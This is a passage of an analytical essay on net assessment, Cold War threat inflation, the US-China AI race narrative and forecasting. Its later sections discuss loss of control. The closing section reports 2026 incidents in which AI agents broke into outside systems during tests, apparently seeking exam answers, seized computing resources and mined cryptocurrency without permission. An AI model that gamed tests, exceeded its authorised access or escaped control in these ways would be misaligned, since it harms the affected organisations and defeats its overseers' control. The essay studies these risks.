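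The defenders' three main cases are real, and in each the office took up the right subject before most of the Pentagon did. But only the Soviet estimate was specific enough to be clearly right or wrong, and the forecasts with the most numbers did worst. The public record supports the claim that Marshall was unusually good at choosing what to study, but not the stronger claim that he could predict how things would turn out.

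There are three possible explanations for the good cases, and they would leave different traces.

If the method was responsible for the office's successful judgments, other people who used it should also do well. Marshall's successor ran the office from 2015, and Britain's defence ministry set up its own net assessment office in 2022. Researchers could compare their judgments with those of ordinary intelligence staff asked the same questions on the same day. The Soviet case gives the method some support, because Marshall reached the right answer by reasoning about prices and factories. The 1989 projections are weak evidence for or against the method, because they came from a standard economic model.

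If the office's successes came from Marshall's own judgment, the quality of its work should have fallen when he left, and studies on subjects he picked should have done better than studies that contractors proposed. The office's contract files could show who proposed each study.

If the office's successes have been remembered selectively, a complete list of its judgments would contain many confident ones that proved wrong. Researchers could check this if the assessments more than 25 years old were declassified. They could draw a random sample, as the Pentagon's auditors did with the office's contracts, and have readers who don't know who wrote the assessments copy out every claim about the future. The readers could then score these claims against the official intelligence estimates of the same date. Many of the estimates on the Soviet Union are already public.

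Until somebody does this, the best guess is that selective memory explains a good part of the office's reputation, though not the Soviet estimate. The rest seems to come more from Marshall's choice of questions than from any procedure, since he left no manual and people learned the work by sitting near him.

For AI, this suggests trusting a good assessor more on which factors will matter than on figures. Someone who said in 2026 that electricity, chip supply or laboratory security would decide much of the competition could well be right, as RAND was about the Pacific. A figure for Chinese computing power in 2040 would deserve very little trust, because economists with forty years of data got China's growth wrong by more than half, and AI has only a few years of measurements.

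The office's record also suggests comparing any forecast about AI models with a simple baseline, such as a continuation of the recent trend, just as the RAND projections can be compared with the growth of the 1980s. The AI Futures Project is easier to judge than Marshall's office was because it publishes dated forecasts with probabilities. A common way to score these is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always says 50 percent.

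The same group also published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people. It reads much like the climate scenario, but the group called it their best guess at the time, so readers can fairly score it as a forecast. They can also fairly ask whether any similar story about China or AGI is meant as a forecast, and ask its author before the dates arrive.

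## The charge that net assessment exaggerates threats and cannot be proved wrong

Few of the office's judgments were specific enough to score for accuracy, and its critics think this vagueness protected it. They make two accusations that people often treat as one. The first is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence allows. The critics argue that an office paid to study rivals will find them. The second is unfalsifiability, which means that no event could show the office's claims to be wrong. The two accusations are hard to sustain together, because a critic can prove exaggeration only if the claim was definite enough to compare with what happened.

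### The critics and the replies

Marshall's retirement made the argument public. The Diplomat's *Is the Pentagon's Andrew Marshall the Leo Strauss of Military Analysis* (2015) reported that most commentators were aggressively taking sides. The fullest attack was a December 2014 essay in The National Interest by Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame.

Desch mainly objects that Marshall claimed not to give concrete advice but had a consistent agenda of preparing the United States for a long rivalry that it should be ready to win by force. He quotes Marshall's description, in a 1972 RAND report, of the arms competition with the Soviet Union as "for planning purposes, endless". He also thinks Marshall read Soviet behaviour in the worst light. When Marshall concluded that Soviet officers were planning to fight a nuclear war, he wanted the United States to plan for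 one too. Desch asks why Marshall thought the competition so urgent when he knew that the Soviet economy was in trouble and had learned from interviews with émigrés that the Soviet army had deep ethnic divisions.

One answer is that Marshall wanted to know a rival's weaknesses to use them, and that a country with a failing economy and thousands of nuclear weapons is still dangerous. There is also evidence that he didn't always lean towards alarm. Krepinevich and Watts credit him with seeing the weaknesses of the Warsaw Pact's armies and with challenging worst-case intelligence estimates that showed an "exaggerated threat" to NATO. Desch says Marshall consistently thought the Soviet Union used its resources more efficiently than the United States did, but this claim fits badly with Marshall's 1975 letter to Congress, which suggested that Soviet weapons factories were less efficient than the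 CIA assumed.

His office even paid for research that contradicted the hawks. In 1995 the contractor BDM finished a study for it, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, which concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how far Soviet leaders were themselves deterred. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the finding did the office no harm.

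Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, made a different criticism in Foreign Policy in 2014. The line above his article, which the veterans' group VFP Gainesville reposted as *Yoda Has Left the Building*, was that Marshall "hasn't had a new idea since the 1970s". If so, he would have tended to see any new rival as another Soviet Union. The criticism is partly fair about precision weapons, since the idea came from Soviet writers of that decade, but it is unfair about China, which the office took up in the 1990s. Desch himself calls China's rise the country's major strategic challenge, though he adds that plenty of other strategists reached that view without Marshall.

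Defenders and critics agree that outsiders could check very little. By Desch's count, the office had produced roughly 25 net assessments, and the Pentagon had declassified one. *The Man From ONA*, an earlier profile in The Nation, complained that newspapers treated Marshall with the reverence usually reserved for incoming presidents. According to a review reposted by Strategic Study India (2015), Marshall was prouder of the network of scholars he had developed than of any assessment. Many of the people best able to judge the office's warnings had therefore trained there.

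Even an honest analyst has a reason to warn often. Suppose missing a real threat would do a country nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the threat is above 10 percent. If every warning concerned a threat with a 10 percent chance, nine in ten would prove false, but the harm they prevented would about equal the harm they caused. Frequent warning becomes exaggeration when an analyst who believes the chance is 10 percent writes that the rival "will" attack. Private interests also favor warning, because a false alarm costs the country money but analysts seldom lose their jobs over one. Contractors whose income depends on competition with a rival also have little reason to report that the rival has lost interest in competing.

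### The missile gap and Team B

Later evidence exposed exaggeration in two Cold War cases, the missile gap and Team B. Neither was the work of the Office of Net Assessment. The missile gap came more than a decade before the office existed, and a director of the CIA commissioned Team B.

In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The figure comes from an autumn 2026 article in Foreign Policy, which the news site Minval summarised in Russian. Air force analysts had based the forecast on how many missiles Soviet factories could make. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy made the predicted gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

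American satellites then began to photograph the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 an official intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the true number was about four. The forecasters had assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many missiles as their factories could produce, but Khrushchev had chosen not to build many of the first Soviet missile, which was huge, expensive and slow to fuel.

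Marshall was then at RAND. Desch reports that Marshall was a consultant to the Gaither Committee, an official panel that warned President Eisenhower in 1957 of growing vulnerability, and that he worked on the side for Kennedy's campaign. Desch argues that the secret intelligence Marshall saw should have shown him that the missile gap was a myth. But Desch is inferring what Marshall knew, and the air force kept disputing the lower figures even after the satellite photographs arrived.

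American officials then made the opposite mistake. In 1965 McNamara, the defense secretary, said that Moscow had given up trying to match the number of American missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

That error helped critics persuade George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, to let outsiders review the agency's evidence in 1976. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, worked under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Desch calls the exercise "preposterous" and says Marshall contributed to it.

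### Warnings that survive any result

Team B also considered whether the Soviet navy could find submarines without listening for them. American intelligence had seen no such system in service. The panel found this absence hard to understand, given how much Moscow had spent on research, and treated it as a reason for worry, suggesting that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

This reasoning is common because each step can be true. The table lists the usual replies and what would make each one fair.

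| What happens | What the person who gave the warning can say | What would justify the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The rival builds the weapon | The warning was right | The warning gave a rough number and date |
| The rival doesn't build it | The warning worked | The government acted, and the rival changed course afterwards |
| Nobody can find it | The rival is hiding it | The analyst said beforehand how likely a search was to find it |
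| The rival builds it much later | Only the timing was wrong | The original forecast covered the later date |

A warning that helps avert a threat looks false afterwards, so the second reply is worth considering. It does not explain the missile case, because Khrushchev made the choices that kept the Soviet force small before most of the American build-up.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed search should lower an analyst's estimate that a rival is hiding something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has a secret force, and a search that would find such a force 80 percent of the time finds nothing. The chance that the force exists falls to about 17 percent (0.1 divided by 0.6). If the search had only a 10 percent chance of finding the force, the estimate falls only to about 47 percent. An analyst can therefore stay almost as confident after a failed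 search only by accepting that the search was unlikely to find the force. If the search never reports a force that doesn't exist, finding nothing can't raise the estimate.

Some of Marshall's claims are hard to test. An "endless" competition has no date on which an observer could say it had failed to continue, and the forecast in "Asia 2025" that China would be a persistent competitor fitted both a strong China and a weak one. Desch also finds that Marshall's early work explained Soviet weapons by the habits of Soviet organisations and doubted that each side simply reacted to the other, whereas in 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". Someone who can choose between these theories after the event can explain whatever the rival does. The theories are compatible, because organisations can react slowly and in their own way, but to make a testable claim Marshall would have had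 to say in advance which kind of behaviour he expected.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) defends Marshall by saying he thought predictions were a dangerous foundation for national security. This is a good reply to anyone who blames him for a wrong prediction, but it doesn't answer the charge that his work cannot be proved wrong, because events can't contradict someone who makes no predictions. A diagnosis can still be tested, even if it predicts nothing. Marshall's statement that defence took 10 to 20 percent of Soviet output described the situation at the time, and new information could have shown it to be wrong.

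### Making a claim that can fail

A warning can be tested if it gives an indicator with a date, a probability, and a result that would lower the estimate, and if someone who doesn't depend on the author reviews it. The air force's forecast of 500 missiles by 1960 was wrong, but it gave an indicator with a date, so people could see the error. That made it a better kind of claim than one about persistent competition.

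A probability helps officials decide how much to spend on a danger and lets others score the analyst over many forecasts. Before they know the answer, analysts should also write down what result would lower their estimate, because people who have given a warning find it easy to explain away whatever follows. Analysts could have avoided a good deal of argument about Soviet missiles in 1961 by committing beforehand to halve their estimate if satellites covered the likely sites and found fewer than 50 launchers.

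Choosing the reviewers is the hardest part, as Team B shows. Its members came from outside the CIA, but the people who chose them wanted a more alarming estimate and picked members who already held that view. Such a panel can test whether an estimate is too mild, but not whether it is too alarming. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, by Klaassen and McDonald, is a newer example. It is part of a Stimson Center project modelled on the CIA's Red Cell, which the agency set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to challenge its own assumptions, and it questions the belief that the country with the best model takes everything. Such exercises are useful for finding weak assumptions, but their reviewers, like Team B's members, have chosen a side. To score a forecast, an agency would do better to pick reviewers at random from qualified people, or to appoint equal numbers from each camp and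 have them agree on the test beforehand.

### How companies used the idea of an AI race

The belief that the United States is in a race with China to build the most powerful AI invites both charges. American worries grew in 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race, as well as a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

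Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, has traced how companies used the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and others. Its examples include these:

- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China, according to The New Yorker, and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".
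- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In its advice on the 2025 AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

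Some people who promoted the idea also sold AI to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

This is solid evidence that companies promoted the story and could gain from it, since most of it comes from testimony, advertising and published documents. It doesn't show that they invented the story or didn't believe it. Officials also had their own reasons for promoting it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the framing largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Transformer discloses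 that its own main funder has financed RAND and CSET, which it names among the bodies that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

The story of an AI race with China has been useful to people who want opposite policies. Anthropic cites the rivalry as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the argument fits both sides of the chip dispute, it gives little reason to choose either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator using nearly the same words about beating China, and argues that this framing has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race banner a "critical asset" for American AI firms.

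*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the narrative of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. These claims are about a race to superintelligence. The United States and China do compete over chips, exports and military AI, and Chinese leaders talk about this openly.

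The autumn 2026 article in Foreign Policy compares this belief with the missile gap. According to Minval's summary, the article argues that Washington may be making a more basic mistake than in the 1950s, because it measures the quality of models while Beijing measures how widely people use them. The comparison is loose, because the air force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it didn't have, whereas hardly anyone now claims that China has the best models. If Americans are exaggerating, they are mostly exaggerating what Chinese leaders are trying to do and what would follow if China caught up. The article still warns that nobody can recall or switch off a Chinese open-weight model once people around the world have downloaded it.

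### How large a lead would be enough?

Warnings about the AI race can often be maintained whatever the evidence shows. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) says that the United States risks losing the contest, then explains that China isn't competing to develop the best AI. Both statements may be true, since a country can win markets with cheaper products. But a reader who accepts the warning will conclude that China is winning through adoption if its models trail American ones, and winning outright if they don't.

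The size of the lead has the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Any other estimate could also be used to argue for competing, since a shorter lead would be more alarming and a longer one would be worth protecting.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer and infers that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. By that reasoning, a six-month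 lead already allows a delay of nearly six months. But he also wants the lead to be as large as possible, and without a figure at which the country would start to slow down, the advice is always to wait.

Qian thinks much of the alarm comes from mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. Commentators point to famous researchers who went home to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Commentators also point to China's huge electricity output, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity the country consumes, and power can't replace missing chips. Inferring the strength of China's models from its electricity supply is much like inferring the size of a country's missile force from its factories. However, Qian is asking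 whether these strengths would matter during a short slowdown, and electricity and talent would matter more over ten years.

### Anthropic's forecast as a test

Anthropic makes its own case in *2028*, published on its website on 14 May 2026, which sets out two scenarios. If Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and speeds up adoption, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. If it doesn't, Chinese models will be only a few months behind. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage.

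Anthropic has a stake in the answer because tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also wants a law against distillation, which here means training a model on a rival's outputs without permission, and that would protect its product. Its access to unpublished models may make it better informed than its critics, but outsiders can't check what it has seen.

Jeffrey Ding, whose historical work favours slow diffusion, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that Anthropic allows for only two futures and shows no openness to contrary evidence. He also says that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. That is a little unfair, because the new paper expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which could include 2027. One of Ding's own readers objected that he had hardly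 considered the chance of very fast progress. But Ding is right that anyone who sets a deadline should say what they will conclude if it is missed.

The debate over chip controls shows how claims about AI competition can become impossible to disprove. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, and takes this as a reason to doubt them. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and concludes that the controls should be tighter. If supporters treat a wider gap as evidence that controls work and a narrower one as a reason to strengthen them, no gap could count against the controls. Opponents can make the same mistake by calling the controls unnecessary when China trails and useless when it catches up.

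The loose claim is "China will catch up unless Washington tightens its chip controls." A testable version might read:

"If Chinese companies' access to American chips, bought or rented, halves by the end of 2027, there is a 60 percent chance that the best Chinese model publicly available on 31 December 2028 will score no higher than the best American model had by 31 December 2027. If access doesn't fall, the chance is 15 percent. Both scores will come from the same version of the same index."

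The percentages are invented, and Anthropic would have to supply its own. The table shows how to read the result.

| | Lag under 12 months | Lag of 12 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips fell by half | Counts against the claim | Supports the claim |
| Access to chips didn't fall | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim |

The author has to commit to both rows of the table beforehand because only one will happen. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim and to a rival view that tighter controls make no difference, so that the chance of a lag of at least 12 months is 15 percent with or without them. If access falls and the lag is under 12 months, the reader's confidence in the claim should drop from 50 to 32 percent (0.40 divided by 0.40 plus 0.85). If the lag is 12 months or more, it should rise to 80 percent (0.60 divided by 0.60 plus 0.15). One result can't be conclusive,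 since a new training method could change the lag for reasons unrelated to chips, but evidence from yearly checks would accumulate.

The reviewer's main task would be to measure access to chips. Without an agreed figure, Anthropic could say after a bad result that Washington had never really tightened the controls, and Nvidia could say after a good one that the controls had little to do with it. They could already argue over the rule on rented chips that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026.

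### Reasons to take the warnings seriously

People with something to sell can still be right about a threat. British aircraft makers stood to gain from warnings about German rearmament in the 1930s, but Germany was in fact rearming.

Governments have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. McNamara's underestimate of Soviet missiles lasted several years. An analyst who remembers only the missile gap will be badly prepared for cases like these, and a lag of only months would leave little time to correct the error.

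China's public aims also give the warnings some support. Besides the 2017 target, the five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says that the country will explore development paths for general AI, according to Transformer, which reads the wording as cautious. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the gap in model quality narrowed sharply in 2025. The commission, which recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, now describes a Chinese strategy of adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough. It leaves open whether Beijing prefers that strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. The commission was right to revise its diagnosis in this way, but it would be easier to trust if it had said in 2024 what might change its mind.

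The consequences could be serious even if nobody in Beijing thinks of the competition as a race. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that a country with much better models might hack its rival at will, and the victim would have no good way to retaliate. In a working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contest between the two superpowers and another between companies as real, and says that neither is meaningfully regulated.

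Sceptics should also have to say what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise, someone who calls the race a fiction can dismiss a Chinese founder's talk of AGI as a pitch to investors and a government document as a vague slogan, and take the lack of known secret projects as proof that none exists. Sceptics could agree, for example, to reconsider if Chinese companies all stopped publishing their best models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private. But by Minval's account, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the leading Chinese models, in August, after a two-week delay over its hacking abilities. On that evidence, Chinese companies have not all stopped.

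If China does start a crash programme, an assessor will also have to ask why. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after Washington declared itself in a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant said that the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. A Chinese crash programme in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that one was already under way in 2025.

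## When the main danger is not a rival state

Arguments about threat inflation concern how dangerous a rival is, but AI also poses dangers that don't require one. An AI system could escape its owner's control, a handful of criminals could use one to build a weapon, or a company could put one in charge of something important before the system was ready. An assessor who judged China correctly could therefore still miss all of these dangers.

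### What a two-sided comparison takes for granted

Marshall's method requires a particular kind of opponent. He needed Soviet organisations whose habits lasted for decades to explain Soviet weapons, and a budget, even a secret one, to estimate the burden of Soviet defence. Cost imposition works only on leaders who notice a threat and pay to meet it. Deterrence requires a headquarters that can receive a warning and call off an attack. The opponent must also have aims that American policy can frustrate or make more expensive.

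The analyst also assumes that harm to one side benefits the other. Suppose an index puts the United States at 120 and China at 100, and an AI accident lowers both scores by 30 points, to 90 and 70. Both countries are much worse off, but the American lead is still 20. If China lost 50 points instead, the lead would double to 40, and a careless reader would count the accident as an American gain. Looking only at the gap between the scores hides a shared hazard, meaning a danger that harms all competitors whichever of them causes it.

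Nuclear war was a shared hazard in the Cold War too, as Eisenhower's diary entry on the damage it would cause shows. But it would most likely have begun with a decision in Moscow or Washington, so an analyst who studied Soviet leaders and forces was also studying the hazard. The most serious AI accident may not begin with a government's decision, so an analyst who studies Beijing just as closely may learn nothing about it.

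The five national security problems that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out in a February 2025 RAND paper help show where net assessment applies. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month.

| RAND's problem | Source of the harm | What a two-sided comparison can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A state that gains a sudden advantage | Compare how close each state is and how well each could survive an attack |
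| Systemic shifts in national power | States that adopt AI better than others | Compare adoption, much as Marshall's office compared armies |
| Empowered nonexperts | Individuals and small groups | Very little |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acting on its own | Very little |
| Instability | Governments and companies racing for dominance | Describe what each side fears, but not the harm their haste does to both |

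The table has no separate row for accidents in a hurried deployment, though a race would make them more likely. In a video that accompanied the testimony, RAND's Mitre urged the government to plan for a loss of control and for a technological surprise that puts China ahead. Washington would probably want to speed up after a Chinese surprise, but after a loss of control it might need Beijing's help to shut down computers in China.

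### An AI system outside its owners' control

Mitre's example is an AGI that programs well enough to "break out of the box", act across the internet and resist being turned off. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel gave a more practical definition of loss of control, as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

Analysts can't study an AI system the way they study a rival state's organisations, because it has no ministries competing for money and no budget to project five years ahead. Cost imposition fails too, because a system that has taken over other people's computers isn't spending its own resources.

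It is also unclear which side of the comparison an AI system belongs on. An American company's new model counts as an American strength until it escapes its developer's control, after which it may threaten the United States as much as China.

Analysts can still examine their own side, as Marshall insisted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. An analyst could compare companies on all three. China would then appear mainly as another place where developers could lose control of a model.

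### Misuse by small groups

Mitre warned that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to untrained people how to make a dangerous weapon, such as destructive computer code. Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he instead expects the main danger to national security to come from individuals and small groups that gain access to weapons of mass destruction or run mass campaigns to break down social cohesion.

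An assessor has no long data series for a group that formed last spring and is unknown to the police. The group has no territory to threaten, and it may not care about retaliation. At best, an assessor can estimate how many people could do the harm. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can make a certain weapon, and one such person in 100,000 would try to use it in a given year. That would mean an average of one attempt a century. If AI spread the same ability to a million people with the same inclinations, the average would be ten attempts a year.

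Those numbers are invented, and knowing how to make a weapon isn't the same as making it. Mitre acknowledged this but added that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers too. The example shows that the danger could grow a thousandfold while the balance between the United States and China stayed the same.

When the main danger is not a rival state, comparing attackers with defenders would be more useful than comparing rival countries. For example, analysts could compare how quickly an inexperienced attacker could find a flaw in hospital software with how quickly the hospital could repair it. American and Chinese hospitals would both be defenders. Comparing countries becomes useful again if a government arms the attackers, because analysts can watch a government and diplomats can threaten it.

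### Accidents in a hurried deployment

Assessors have plenty of data on accidents, but the usual measures can count a danger as a strength. If assessors treat adoption like readiness, a country that adopts AI faster looks stronger. An American power company that hands its control room to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a year before its Chinese counterpart raises the American score even if the agents aren't ready. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy encourages the same mistake by favoring speed.

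*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats managing such risks as part of competing. This view fits Marshall's approach quite well when an accident stays within one country, because an assessor could subtract the likely losses from the gains of adopting early.

Many failures would not stay within one country. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software relies on. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. American and Chinese companies use much of the same free software, so one neglected flaw can expose both.

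### How rivalry produces the danger

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and warns that cutting corners will do more harm as the systems become more capable. A flaw that is a nuisance in a consumer product could be catastrophic in a system with access to critical networks.

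Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had put this idea into a short mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu). A high μ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
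- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its chosen safety level *s*, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, everyone faces a 40 percent chance of disaster, however careful the losers were. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams.

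#### Two teams

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, and suppose that neither team knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, for an average cost of 0.005. Cutting safety stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

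*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

This gives a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Both teams reason the same way, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The follower can still win by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the follower, so the follower will take the risk whenever it can win with any safety left. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety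 level of 0.6.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1.5 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0 | 33 percent | 30 percent |
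| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 3 | 0 | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1.5 | 70 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |

In the model, danger always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance otherwise, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have less reason to do these things, so ignorance is safest. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other variables. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

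Kreps worries most about a long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but they are concerned with carelessness, while she is concerned with wars that start by miscalculation. If both arguments are right, publishing each laboratory's progress would reduce the risk of war but increase the temptation to cut corners.

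#### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, nobody is uncertain about how safe a design is, and the teams go straight to their final choices instead of adjusting step by step.

The model has larger omissions when applied to AI companies in 2026. Its race ends with a single winner and result, but real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. The model leaves out governments that regulate the teams and customers who refuse to buy from a careless one. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, though in practice some of it makes a product better, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A team that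 underestimated the danger would take even fewer precautions.

The model's percentages are not forecasts, but they show that teams can together accept a large chance of disaster even though each one fears it. A net assessor who looked only for hostile intentions would miss the cause of that risk.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, apparently looking for the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems six days later, on 19 July. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about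 unauthorised activity by its agents.

Other developers had similar incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its models reached real systems during tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a May case in which one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three companies. In December 2025, researchers working with an Alibaba model had reported that its agents tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The Alibaba case caused much less alarm than the others, but it matters to a net assessor because the same kind of failure has now appeared in both the United States and China.

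Some companies slowed down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October with tighter security. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

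The delays are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the racing model, because two leading companies held back while their competitors kept working. But each delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong.

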